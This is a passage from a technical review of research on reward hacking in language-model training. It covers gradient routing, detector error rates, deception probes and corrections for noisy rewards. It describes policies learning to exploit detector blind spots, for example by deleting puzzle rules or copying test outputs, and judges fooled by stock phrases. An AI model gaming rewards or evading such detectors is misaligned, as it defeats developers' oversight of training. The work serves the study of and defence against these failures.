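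Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Even with 40% unlabelled (a TPR of 60%), routing removed as much Spanish as filtering with a TPR of about 99.2%. Leakage was lower in larger models, although the largest was tiny by current standards. The main drawback was slightly worse English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the routed model's English was about as good as that of a filtered model after 80% of its training.

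English and Spanish are easy to tell apart, which probably helps. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) studied subjects that overlap more with ordinary text: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The models had 800 million parameters and a separate removable module for each subject. To measure how much ability in a subject remained after removing its module, the researchers calculated how far through its training an ordinary model would reach the same performance.

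With half of the labels missing, the filtered model knew as much about the removed subjects as an ordinary model does 85% of the way through training, while the routed model knew as much as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through. Routing therefore tolerated missing labels better than filtering did, but it was still far from removing the knowledge completely. Some of the remaining knowledge is unavoidable, because general text also helps a model predict specialised text.

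### A detector that misses whole kinds of hack

The missing labels in these experiments had no pattern for a policy to exploit. Ward and colleagues tested a detector with a systematic blind spot by training Qwen3-8B on the number puzzles of Khalifa and colleagues. The detector was the simple program from the first section, which flags only answers that replace the test with one that always passes. It missed answers that removed the rule against reusing numbers or swapped in an easier puzzle.

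They first fine-tuned the model on examples that included some hacks. The model then hacked in 4.7% of its answers, and 2.0% of all answers contained the kind of hack that the detector could flag, so the detector's initial TPR was about 43%. The last column of the table gives results on puzzles without a loophole.

| Training | Answers that hacked | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% | 60% |
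| Penalty on flagged answers | about 26% | – |
| Two adapters but no routing | about 22% | similar to GRAFT |
| GRAFT | 1.6% | 79% |
| GRAFT without an anchor environment | 0.4% | 78% |

Under the penalty, the policy stopped replacing the test and instead learned to remove the rule about reusing numbers. The size of the penalty made little difference, as the break-even condition predicts for a kind of hack that the detector never catches.

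With GRAFT, the policy kept using the hack that the detector could flag, in up to 38% of rollouts while both adapters were on. Other kinds of hack did not become more common. If they stayed at their initial 2.7%, the detector's true positive rate (TPR) rose to about 93% when hacking peaked. Under a penalty, the same detector's TPR fell almost to zero.

Deleting the forget adapter then removed most of the hacking. Routing caused this, because a model with two adapters but no routing still hacked in about 22% of its answers after deletion. The GRAFT results come from eight runs, and those for each of the other training methods come from three.

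The forget adapter also affected some other coding tasks. On a version of LeetCode problems with editable tests, the GRAFT model hacked 40% of the time with the adapter and 10% after its deletion, compared with 11.5% for the model before reinforcement learning. Most of these hacks copied the expected answers from the visible test into the program, which is impossible in the number puzzles, so the adapter seems to have learned something broader than one exploit. But in four of five other variations with different prompts, it raised hacking by no more than about 2 percentage points.

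Ward and colleagues chose environments in which penalties fail, so these results do not show how often routing would beat a penalty in practice. Routing also had less of an advantage when only half the puzzles had a loophole. In that case, inoculation prompting, which needed no detector during training, did as well as GRAFT.

### Very low detection rates

To test lower TPRs, Ward and colleagues trained SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, in six simple environments. In one, the model answers questions such as "What color is a banana?" It earns 1 point for the right answer and 0.1 more for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite", up to 0.3. The detector flags the last three words but never "indeed". Penalising flagged answers taught the model to say "indeed" every time. Across the six environments, filtering also led mostly to hacks the detector could not flag.

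The researchers then made the detector flag only a random 50%, 25% or 10% of the hacks it could recognise. At every level, GRAFT led to less hacking than a penalty did, and it often reduced hacking substantially even at 10%. But it often led to worse performance on the task itself.

The actual TPR was lower than these percentages because they exclude hacks the detector could not catch. In the banana environment, only about a fifth of the untrained model's hacks contained a flagged word, so at the 10% setting the detector would initially have caught about 2% of all hacks.

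In a larger experiment, Ward and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-32B on records of AI agents doing programming tasks, and half of the records contained hacks. They labelled a random 20% of the hacks, which simulates a detector with a TPR of 20% and no false alarms. Filtering out the labelled records would still leave hacks in 44% of the remaining data.

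They then prompted the GRAFT model to look for ways to pass 99 new tasks without doing the intended work. It hacked none of them, so its true rate of hacking is probably below about 3%. The untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each hacked about 30% of the time, and a model with two adapters but no routing hacked about 80% of the time.

It is unclear why the GRAFT model hacked less than one that had never trained on hacks. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that refusing to hack may also be the wrong response when a user explicitly asks for a hack. Without the special prompt, nearly every method, including two adapters with no routing, produced hacks on fewer than about 5% of tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence about ordinary use. The researchers also trained only one model per method.

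### Why missed hacks might not reach the retain adapter

Little of what a model learns from missed hacks remains after deletion, even though these hacks earn full reward and update both adapters. Ward and colleagues propose three reasons for this.

One explanation, which the researchers call preempting exploration, is that learning flagged hacks keeps the policy from exploring other kinds. A policy that already earns full reward from a flagged hack gains nothing by switching to another kind. The most common hack also tends to take over, because policy gradient methods favour common outputs. This explanation fits the number puzzles, where the flagged kind was the most common at the start. It can't explain the fine-tuning results, because a fixed dataset contains the same hacks whatever the model learns. It also can't explain the results in the simple environments where the policy kept producing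 both kinds of hack.

Another possible reason is inoculation. Once the forget adapter makes a missed hack likely, the model has less to learn from each example. In fine-tuning, the gradient on a token's score is proportional to 1 minus the probability the model gives that token. If the forget adapter raises that probability from 1% to 90%, the gradient reaching the retain adapter falls to about a tenth. The benefit is less clear in reinforcement learning, because a more likely hack also appears in more rollouts.

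*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) tests a simpler form of this idea. Researchers train an adapter to have the bad behaviour, freeze it while the model learns the task, and then remove it. GRAFT did better than this method in the 32B experiment, which suggests that a fixed adapter doesn't capture everything that routing does, but the evidence is weak because each method was run only once.

The last proposal is absorption, which Cloud and colleagues suggested in 2024. They suggested that labelled examples create features in the removable part of the model, and that these features also help to predict similar unlabelled examples. This reduces the prediction errors that would otherwise train the rest of the model to learn the same thing. If this happens, an update from a missed hack mostly strengthens features that the forget adapter already has.

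The evidence for absorption is mixed. In the Spanish experiment, Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabelled stories would update a trained model. Spanish stories caused much larger relative updates than English ones in the removable parameters, but updates of similar size in the other parameters. That similarity seems hard to reconcile with such low leakage, though Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. Ward and colleagues did not find a strong separation between adapters in exploratory tests, and Roland and colleagues did not test absorption directly.

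Adapter design may matter too. Ward and colleagues got weaker separation with LoRA adapters, which modify a model's existing weight matrices instead of adding neurons. If two adapters both add freely to the same matrix, an unflagged hack changes them identically, and neither can specialise. But Roland and colleagues found little difference between the two designs when they trained models from scratch.

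### What false alarms cost

A false alarm does less immediate harm under gradient routing than under a penalty. In the earlier group of 16 honest rollouts, a penalty gave the wrongly flagged solution a negative advantage. Under GRAFT, the solution's advantage is +1.81, the same as the other solutions', but it trains only the forget adapter.

The deployed model therefore loses that rollout, much as it would under filtering. But routing could cost more than filtering, because the forget adapter gets better at honest work. As a simple model, suppose that each unflagged honest rollout adds one unit of skill to each adapter, and each flagged one adds two units to the forget adapter. The retain adapter's share of the total is then

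(1 − FPR) / 2

This is 50% with no false positives, 45% at a false positive rate of 10%, and 30% at a rate of 40%. During training, the two adapters work together. Once they solve every problem, all rollouts earn the same reward and learning stops, even if the retain adapter has only a third of the skill. Training in the anchor environment can make up some of the difference if the skills it teaches are similar enough.

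The formula suggests that random false alarms do modest damage, but false alarms that follow a pattern could be much worse. For example, if a detector flags all honest work that edits a test file, the anchor environment is the only place the retain adapter can learn to edit test files.

Absorption could then spread the loss to related skills. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single number in a model's activations, that number also came to represent words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". Shilov and colleagues saw a similar effect when they used routing to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. On medicine, chemistry and environmental topics, the routed model performed like an ordinary model trained with 38% less compute. A model trained with the same biology articles filtered out performed like one trained with only 7% less.

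### Precision and the base rate

False alarms can also reduce the tolerance for misses. Inoculation and absorption both require the forget adapter to specialise in misbehaviour, which is unlikely if most flagged rollouts are honest. At a base rate of 1%, for example, the detector in the first section had a precision of about 15%, so about 85% of the rollouts it flagged were honest.

But gradient routing lets hacking grow during training, which raises precision. If 38% of rollouts are hacks, as at the peak in the number puzzles, the same detector's precision is about 92%. The next table shows this calculation for Wong and colleagues' deception probe, assuming its TPR and FPR don't change.

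| Probe threshold | TPR | FPR | Precision at a 1% base rate | Precision at a 38% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 13% | 0.8% | 14% | 91% |
| 0.48 | 51% | 9.6% | 5% | 77% |
| 0.29 | 88% | 39.7% | 2% | 58% |

The strictest threshold failed completely as a penalty and would remove few hacks from a dataset if used as a filter. It may be the best of the three for gradient routing, because it wastes the smallest amount of honest work and the method can tolerate many misses. This is a prediction, since none of these studies used such a probe for routing. It also assumes that hacking becomes common, because if hacks stay rare, most flags will be wrong at all three thresholds.

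### Has anyone tested false alarms?

Ward and colleagues varied only the true positive rate of their detectors. Roland and colleagues removed labels but did not add wrong ones. Cloud and colleagues also varied only the share of unwanted examples that had labels.

In an appendix, Shilov and colleagues repeated the Spanish experiment with simulated detectors that covered the full range of TPR and FPR. They sent wrongly flagged English stories to the removable part of the model. When the detector missed some of the Spanish, routing removed substantially more of it than filtering did at most combinations of the two rates, especially at TPRs of 40–80%. The routed model's English was usually worse than the filtered model's, but the gap shrank as the detector got worse.

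This suggests that random false alarms don't necessarily hurt routing more than filtering. However, 10% of the English stories kept their correct labels at every FPR, and the model trained on them with the removable part switched off. These stories served the same purpose as an anchor environment, so false alarms might do more harm for a developer without such trusted data. The comparison also doesn't give a maximum FPR, because it measures routing against filtering, which false alarms also harm.

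In July 2026, an independent researcher, apparently unaware of this appendix, tried routing with a much weaker detector in the coding environment of Wong and colleagues. The detector was a steering vector, the average difference between a model's activations on cheating solutions and on honest ones, calculated from about 20 pairs. It flagged rollouts whose activations pointed in a similar direction.

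On a score from 0 to 1 that weights precision more than recall, no vector made without labelled rollouts got above 0.5. Even vectors fitted to the true labels reached only 0.69. In realistic training runs, routing with steering vectors did not work. Weak vectors miss misbehaviour as well as raising false alarms, so false alarms were not necessarily the cause.

An earlier run that seemed successful was misleading. To save time, the researcher had inserted ready-made hacks into each batch, but no ready-made honest solutions. Routing then reduced hacking to zero even with a vector for the difference between vampires and werewolves, because the inserted hacks differed so much from the model's own writing that an irrelevant vector could separate the two. Tests of gradient routing therefore need hacks and honest work from the same source.

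The researcher also gave the two adapters opposite starting points along the hacking direction, without using a detector. The hacking rate was 53% before deletion and about 20% afterwards. When the researcher reversed the starting points, the deployed model hacked 22% of the time. Each evaluation used only 32 prompts, so the small difference between 20% and 22% is weak evidence that the direction mattered.

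### When routing fails

Gradient routing can fail if what the forget adapter learns from flagged hacks does not carry over to missed ones. Ward and colleagues checked this in three of their small environments by swapping the kinds of hack the detector could flag with those it could not. The percentages in the table follow from the hacking rates they report for the untrained model.

| Environment | Hacks the detector could flag at first | After the swap | Hacking by the final model after the swap |
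|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with filler words | 81% | 19% | about 60% |
| Questions about cities | 59% | 41% | close to zero |
| Answers with flattery | 33% | 67% | close to zero |

They attribute the difference to the share of hacks that the detector could still flag, and this explanation fits these three cases. In the banana environment, however, routing worked even though the detector could flag only about 20% of hacks at the start. That environment had the same filler words and blind spot as the swapped arithmetic task. A detector's initial TPR therefore doesn't reliably predict whether gradient routing will work.

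The method can also fail if the policy stops producing honest attempts, because training then has nothing to reinforce in the retain adapter. This can happen because GRAFT does not reduce the reward for hacking. It happened in a version of a sorting task that rewarded the model for copying the list unsorted. The model copied the list even on prompts where copying got no reward, and it never learned to sort. A penalty did slightly better because it made sorting worthwhile on more prompts.

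Even when routing prevents hacking, the model often learns less of the task than it would under a penalty. Some of what it learns from honest rollouts ends up in the forget adapter, which developers delete. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the damage to wanted knowledge grew in proportion to the amount of data they routed. Leaving out the anchor environment made little difference in the number puzzles, but performance fell almost to zero in two of the six small environments.

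Developers can combine routing with penalties. Ward and colleagues suggest that with several detectors, some could set penalties while others route gradients. With a single detector, developers can limit penalties for flagged rollouts to the anchor steps, as in the small environments, although this gives the policy some incentive to evade the detector.

### A simpler rival in the original test

Cloud and colleagues' original evidence from reinforcement learning has turned out to be weaker than it looked. They trained a small policy on a grid containing a diamond and a ghost. The goal was to reach the diamond, but the reward for the two squares differed in only some episodes. In the others, reaching the ghost also earned full reward. The policy could see which squares were under oversight, and ordinary training taught it to avoid the ghost only when the rewards differed.

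Gradient routing, which used one part of the network for each square, did much better than the other methods. With 5% oversight, it performed about as well as they did with 30%.

Other researchers later repeated the experiment and added early stopping to ordinary training. They set aside some of the overseen episodes, tested the policy on them at intervals, and kept the version that scored best. With this change, ordinary training mostly matched gradient routing, though it did slightly worse when only 1% of episodes had oversight.

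Early stopping worked because the overseen episodes were a random sample with correct labels. A detector with a blind spot can't provide such a sample, because a policy that had switched to undetected hacks would appear honest. The criticism therefore applies less to the number puzzles, where the detector missed whole kinds of hack. But Ward and colleagues did not compare GRAFT with early stopping on a small, carefully labelled sample, so it is unknown how much of GRAFT's advantage would remain.

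## How can a detector's error rates be measured and corrected for?

A small sample of carefully labelled outputs can show how often a detector errs. Collecting one is hard because misbehaviour is usually rare and the policy's outputs change during training. With estimates of the TPR and FPR, a developer can choose a better threshold, add a second detector or adjust the reward to allow for the errors. For errors that none of these methods can correct, the remaining option is to replace some of the detector's verdicts with trusted ones.

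### How many outputs need labels?

Suppose a developer labels 50 hacks by hand and finds that the detector flagged 45 of them. The estimated TPR is 90%, with a standard error of

√[TPR × (1 − TPR) / number of hacks]

The standard error is about 4.2 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way. If 1% of rollouts are hacks, finding 50 hacks takes about 5,000 randomly chosen rollouts. Halving the margin would take 200 hacks, or about 20,000 rollouts.

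The FPR is much easier to estimate than the TPR, because the same 5,000 rollouts include about 4,950 honest ones. That is enough to estimate an FPR of 5% to within 0.6 percentage points, so nearly all the uncertainty about J comes from the TPR.

Labelling only the flagged outputs takes less work, but it measures precision without revealing any misses. In the first section's example of 10,000 rollouts, the detector flagged 585, including 90 hacks, and missed 10 hacks among the other 9,415. A developer who labelled all 585 and a random 500 of the rest would more likely than not find no missed hacks. Even then, about 0.6% of the unflagged rollouts, or 56 in total, could be missed hacks, and the TPR could be as low as 62%.

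Small samples can also miss a detector's blind spots. If the detector never catches a kind of hack that makes up 5% of all hacks, a sample of 50 hacks has an 8% chance of containing none of that kind. If the kind makes up 1% of hacks, the chance is 61%.

Developers can avoid a long search by making bad examples themselves. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of a maths dataset and altered the numbers in half of the correct answers, which gave them 747 good answers and 747 bad ones. They prove that the estimate of J is within a relative error δ of the truth, with probability at least 1 − η, if the number of examples of each kind is at least

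2 ln(4/η) / (δ²J²)

Estimating a J of 0.5 to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, would take about 3,500 examples of each kind. This number comes from a cautious bound. For a reward model with a J of 0.46, tested on 747 examples of each kind, the bound on the error is 0.108, whereas the usual standard errors give a margin of about 0.045. A bigger worry is that test examples made by changing one number in a correct answer may not closely resemble the mistakes a policy makes, let alone its hacks.

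### Which outputs should the sample come from?

Error rates measured on one kind of output can be badly wrong for another. Wong and colleagues chose the three thresholds of their deception probe to give false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on their validation data. On coding answers, the same thresholds gave rates of 0.8%, 9.6% and 39.7%.

The policy's outputs also change as it learns, so Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report both error rates, or J with a confidence interval, on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training. They cite tests of a verifier that works without an answer key. It rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong models. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Both error rates could therefore change because the policy improves or the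 problems get harder, even if the policy isn't evading the detector.

Errors can also concentrate in whatever the policy has just learned. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria that answers newly earned credit for, the judge gave credit wrongly for 39% early in training and 65% later. An average over all criteria would have partly hidden this rise.

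Egashira and colleagues tracked error rates at every step of their arithmetic experiments by using a perfect verifier to score the same 256 rollouts that the policy trained on, so they didn't need to generate extra outputs. The policy saw each question only once, so memorised answers couldn't distort the estimates. Most developers don't have a perfect verifier, but they can label a random sample of rollouts from each stage of training.

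A detector's accuracy before training is at best a rough guide to what it will do in training. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while judges at least 92% accurate improved it. In another, a verifier far more accurate than a rule-based checker improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

### Searching for blind spots

A developer can estimate how common errors are from a random sample, but has to search for the errors that a policy might learn to trigger. Ray does this by generating answers designed to fool a verifier, then running both the verifier and a stricter version on each one. Answers that only the stricter version rejects point to a likely bug.

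Ray also ran such answers through existing open-source tools. One maths checker accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong. In all ten, the right value appeared in the text but was not marked as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 wrong answers and all 40 correct ones. But it could read only 76 of the 100 answers, compared with 90 for the first, so it might reject correct answers in unfamiliar formats.

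A third tool accepted none of 80 faulty commands, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. Ray therefore reports the counts behind each percentage and the share of outputs the tool could parse. The percentages describe the generated answers, so they don't estimate how often a verifier would err on a policy's outputs.

Repairing a detector can remove a large share of its errors. Ray's deliberately faulty maths verifier accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut that to 28, and a stricter numerical comparison removed the rest. Judges are harder to repair. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a judge was fine-tuned on the short strings that had fooled it. This prevented all eight collapses that the original judge had caused, but a new search still found strings that got between 9% and 31% of bad answers past the repaired judges.

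### How accurate are current detectors?

Good detectors catch most hacks in ordinary tests. In tests by Wong and colleagues, Qwen and Kimi judges caught 67% and 87% of hacks in coding answers, with false positive rates below 5%. Two models exceeded 93% accuracy on *RH-Detect*.

Detectors did much worse in other tests. Gupta and Joshi report results from *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), by Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, which uses synthetic hacks by coding agents. Detectors are scored by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1 for each category, then averages across categories. A language model scored 0.45, and 0.63 when it could compare ten attempts at once. On hacks classed as semantic, scores stayed between 0 and 0.4.

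Judges also do worse on outputs chosen to fool them. In a study of judges from 2024, also in the survey, Llama-3-70B accepted answers that consisted of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase 81% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 accepted them 6% of the time. Larger judges were not reliably harder to fool.

### Choosing a threshold

A ROC curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold. J is the curve's height above the diagonal line on which the two rates are equal. Lowering the threshold increases J as long as the TPR rises faster than the FPR, so J is highest where the slope of the curve is 1.

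That point is the best choice only if missing 1% of hacks does as much harm as flagging 1% of honest work. If a share π of outputs misbehaves, the average cost of errors per output is

π × (1 − TPR) × cost of a miss + (1 − π) × FPR × cost of a false alarm

Lowering the threshold reduces this cost as long as the slope is greater than

[(1 − π) × cost of a false alarm] / [π × cost of a miss]

The next table applies this to the deception probe. The last two columns show how many times worse a miss must be than a false alarm to justify each step down.

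| Change of threshold | Extra hacks flagged | Extra honest work flagged | Slope | Cost ratio at a 1% base rate | Cost ratio at a 50% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From flagging nothing to 0.85 | 13% | 0.8% | 16 | 6 | 0.06 |
| From 0.85 to 0.48 | 38% | 8.8% | 4.3 | 23 | 0.23 |
| From 0.48 to 0.29 | 37% | 30.1% | 1.2 | 81 | 0.81 |

If both errors are equally harmful, the developer should flag nothing while hacks are rare and use the loosest threshold once half of the rollouts are hacks. But in reinforcement learning the harms usually differ. Training reinforces a hack that the detector misses early on, which leads to more hacks like it, whereas a false alarm under filtering only wastes a sample. It is therefore plausible that a miss is 81 times as harmful as a false alarm when flagged samples are filtered out. That ratio is much less plausible under a large penalty, because a false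 alarm then pushes the policy away from honest work.

A detector's error rates at very strict thresholds are hard to estimate because there is little data at that end of the ROC curve. In *ROC-n-reroll* (2026), Dorner, Chen and colleagues studied a related problem, in which a verifier selects among a finished model's answers. They prove that the shape of the verifier's ROC curve determines how accurate the selected answers are. They also show that accuracy with a lot of computation depends on the curve near an FPR of zero, and generally cannot be predicted from accuracy with little computation. Likewise, a developer who has tested a detector only at an FPR of 5% knows little about its TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

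### Recall or precision?

Advice to set a threshold for high recall and advice to set it for high precision can both mean limiting a detector's misses. Wong and colleagues recommend high recall, even with a high FPR. Gupta and Joshi cite Plesner and colleagues for the advice to put precision first, but Plesner and colleagues study verifiers, whose precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. A verifier loses precision when it accepts bad answers, which correspond to a detector's misses.

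Both pieces of advice are therefore warnings about misses. Suppose half of a policy's answers are hacks and a verifier accepts every answer the deception probe doesn't flag. At the probe's loosest threshold, where its recall is highest, 83% of the accepted answers are honest, compared with only 53% at its strictest. In this example, the verifier's precision rises with the detector's recall.

A verifier can be precise and still reject most good answers. The survey cites *Rate or Fate?* for the advice to maximise J instead of precision alone, because J also accounts for these rejections.

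The current version of Plesner and colleagues' study no longer supports a general preference for precision. In one experiment, they inverted the rewards of correct and incorrect answers separately, each for a whole group at a time. If only one of the two inversions happens, every rollout in the group has the same reward and the group teaches nothing. If both happen, all the advantages reverse. With inversion probabilities *a* and *b*, the average advantage is therefore

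(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)*A* − *abA* = (1 − *a* − *b*)*A*

Swapping *a* and *b* changes neither this average nor the probability of any outcome, so the experiment could not show which kind of error does more harm.

A comparison of two language-model verifiers suggests that a verifier's precision matters as well as how many correct answers it accepts. Both verifiers accepted more than 90% of correct programs, but the policy trained with the 30-billion-parameter verifier reached a peak score of 0.871, compared with 0.704 for the 4-billion-parameter one. The smaller verifier had lower precision, meaning that fewer of the programs it accepted were correct, as a share of the total it accepted. However, each verifier was used in only one run, and precision partly depends on how good the policy's answers are, so low precision may have been a result of poor training as well as a cause.

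### Combining two detectors

Suppose two detectors each have a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%, and their errors are independent. If a flag from either one counts, a hack escapes only when both miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. The TPR therefore rises to 96%, and the FPR rises to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. If both have to flag an output, the TPR falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and the FPR falls to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%.

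However, real detectors tend to make the same mistakes. In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were worth only about two independent votes. Under the usual formula for correlated votes, this implies an average correlation of about 0.44 between their errors. The table shows how such a correlation affects the two detectors.

| Rule | TPR, independent errors | FPR, independent errors | TPR, correlated errors | FPR, correlated errors |
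|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 80% | 5% | 80% | 5% |
| Flag if either fires | 96% | 9.75% | 89% | 7.7% |
| Flag if both fire | 64% | 0.25% | 71% | 2.3% |

If a flag from either detector counts, adding a second detector cuts the miss rate from 20% to 4% when their errors are independent, but only to 11% when they are correlated. If both detectors must flag, the false positive rate is about nine times as high with correlated errors as with independent ones. The miss rates are averages over all hacks, and if both detectors consistently miss the same type of hack, neither rule will flag it.

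*MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, a student project by Budianu and Bejar, rewards an answer only when a verifier and a second judge both accept it. If they wrongly accept bad answers at rates *p* and *q*, both do so at a rate of about *pq*. For a misbehaviour detector, this is equivalent to counting a flag from either one, though describing the rule as agreement can hide that. Misses, here wrongly accepted answers, matter a great deal because the project's training method gives rare successes extra weight, so a single wrongly rewarded answer to a hard problem gets the largest weight possible.

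Running a second detector only on outputs that the first one flags saves computation. In the example of 10,000 rollouts, it would examine only 585. The second detector can only remove false alarms, though, because it never sees the outputs that the first one missed. Gupta and Joshi describe such a system for maths, in which a small language model reviews answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. It improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower.

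More elaborate ways of combining judges have had mixed results. One method that accounts for errors the judges share beat majority voting on most benchmarks. In Kohli's study, combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real judges and independent ones. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either approach in reinforcement learning.

### Correcting the reward for known error rates

A developer who knows the error rates can apply the unbiased label correction from supervised learning to the reward. El Mansouri and colleagues do this by subtracting from each reward the rate at which bad answers earn reward, then dividing by J.

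Correcting rewards for the verifier's error rates has no effect in ordinary GRPO. The correction shifts and rescales every reward, but GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either use Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, or divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without verifier errors. Suppose half of a policy's answers are good, and the verifier accepts 20% of bad answers and rejects 30% of good ones. The corrected rewards have a variance of 0.99. Subtracting the 0.74 due to verifier errors leaves 0.25, the variance of the true rewards.

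The researchers estimated the error rates of three reward models on sets of good and altered answers, then used the models to train two small policies with Dr. GRPO.

| Reward model | Task | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | J | Qwen3-0.6B, before and after correction | Llama-3.2-1B, before and after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | Maths | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 | 72.6 → 74.9 | 64.0 → 68.5 |
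| AceMath-7B-RM | Maths | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 70.9 → 73.2 | 52.5 → 59.2 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Code | 53.0% | 23.3% | 0.24 | 9.0 → 10.5 | 8.6 → 8.7 |

The correction helped in all six cases, but chance could explain much of the gain. In a separate test with GRPO, the researchers tried a correction that should have no effect. Accuracy was 72.8% with it and 76.5% without it, and this 3.7-point difference is larger than four of the six gains in the table.

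In Dr. GRPO, the correction only divides every advantage by J, because subtracting a constant from every reward changes nothing. With a J of 0.46, that makes the reward's influence on the policy about 2.2 times as strong. A developer could get the same result by raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty. Under a KL penalty, noise makes training settle at a lower balance point. The correction can undo this, but it cannot remove the random variation that noise adds. With simulated errors and a J of 0.3, Qwen3-4B scored 24.9% without the correction and 31.6% with it, compared with 52.2% for clean rewards.

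Dividing a misbehaviour penalty by J only makes the penalty larger. At the deception probe's middle threshold, J is 0.41, so a penalty of 3.0 points becomes about 7.2. That happens to fall within the workable range calculated earlier for this threshold, 4.7 to 10.9. At the loosest threshold, the corrected penalty is about 6.2, well above the workable maximum of 2.6.

### Backward and forward corrections

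Gupta and Joshi describe two related methods from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) by Cai, Wang and colleagues. One of them, the backward correction, converts each noisy reward into an unbiased estimate of the true reward. It needs both error rates, and its estimates become very noisy when J is small.

The forward correction leaves the errors in place and reweights the updates so that, on average, they point in the right direction. It needs only the rate at which the verifier rejects good answers, which is the detector's FPR. One set of weights with this property is FPR for an accepted answer and FPR − 1 for a rejected one. The average weights are then

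good answer: (1 − FPR) × FPR + FPR × (FPR − 1) = 0

bad answer: (1 − TPR) × FPR + TPR × (FPR − 1) = FPR − TPR = −J

Good answers have the higher average weight whenever J is positive, and the developer never has to know the TPR.

Cai and colleagues need only the FPR, which is the share of correct answers that their rule-based checker rejects. They estimate it during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small language model. Suppose the checker accepts 100 of 256 rollouts and rejects 156. If the language model reviews 16 of the rejected answers and finds that 2 are correct, about 20 of the 156 are probably correct. The FPR is then about 20 in 120, or one in six, provided that nearly all the accepted answers are correct. This assumption is reasonable for a strict maths checker, but not for a detector that misses many hacks.

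When the checker wrongly rejected answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the corrections raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points compared with a rule-based reward. Egashira and colleagues say the method effectively changes the learning rate.

### When the errors are not random

A correction based on average error rates can fail when the errors depend on the question. Zhu and Kang tested this in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) by replacing correct reference answers with wrong answers the model itself had produced. On three benchmarks, none of five alternative methods, including Cai and colleagues' forward correction, did noticeably better than ordinary GRPO trained on the same wrong labels. On AIME mathematics competition problems, performance began to collapse after 400 steps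 of training on wrong labels, but kept improving with correct ones.

According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction failed even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. It failed because no single pair of rates describes data in which some reference answers are wrong. On a question with a wrong reference answer, the verifier rejects every correct answer and rewards one particular mistake, so J is negative. On other questions J is close to 1. Dividing by the average J makes updates larger on both kinds of question, but updates on questions with wrong reference answers still go in the wrong direction. Rechecking the reference answers was the only remedy that worked.

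A blind spot in the detector causes a similar problem, because dividing by the average J increases the penalty for the kinds of hack the detector catches but leaves the kind it never catches unpenalised. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against errors that a policy can learn to trigger.

### Occasional trusted checks

A trusted verdict can expose a hack that the detector always misses. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a perfect verifier on one step in ten meant that training was only delayed where it would otherwise have plateaued, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step.

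The difference comes from the faulty verifier's effect on the policy during the remaining steps. In runs that would otherwise have plateaued, the faulty verifier eventually rewarded almost every answer, so its steps had no effect and the policy learned only from the trusted steps.

In runs that collapsed, the faulty verifier rewarded a habit that made answers worse. Suppose a worthless answer with the trigger earns 1 point on ordinary steps and nothing on trusted ones. If one step in ten is trusted, that answer earns 0.9 on average, so honest attempts do better only if the policy solves more than 90% of the sums. If every second step is trusted, it earns 0.5 on average and the policy needs to solve only more than half, which is much easier to reach for a policy that starts at 20% and can learn to solve most of them.

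The trusted checks probably have to continue throughout training, because in most runs the policy kept producing the trigger and the faulty verifier kept accepting everything.

A developer could instead check a random share of rollouts at every step. Every kind of hack would then have at least that chance of being caught, even if the detector missed it. Because trusted checks raise no false alarms, the penalty could also be very large. In the coding environment of Wong and colleagues, a hack's lead is 1.95 points at a solve rate of 35%, so a 30-point penalty would cancel that lead if the developer checked 6.5% of rollouts.

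This calculation fails for GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation limits how negative an advantage can be. In a group of 16, the minimum is −3.87, however large the penalty. In the first section's example, an unchecked hack has an advantage of +1.73, so the developer would have to check about 31% of rollouts to bring a hack's average advantage below zero. Dr. GRPO has no such limit, although a single penalty of 30 points would make its updates much more erratic.

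Trusted checks are more useful when developers choose where to use them. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that learned from its own majority votes, except on 20% of the problems, where it received correct labels. These labels prevented collapse when the researchers selected the problems deliberately, but not when they picked them at random. Developers still need random checks to measure error rates, because a sample chosen for its difficulty would make the detector look worse than it is on typical outputs.

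## When is a detector worth more as a check than as a training signal?

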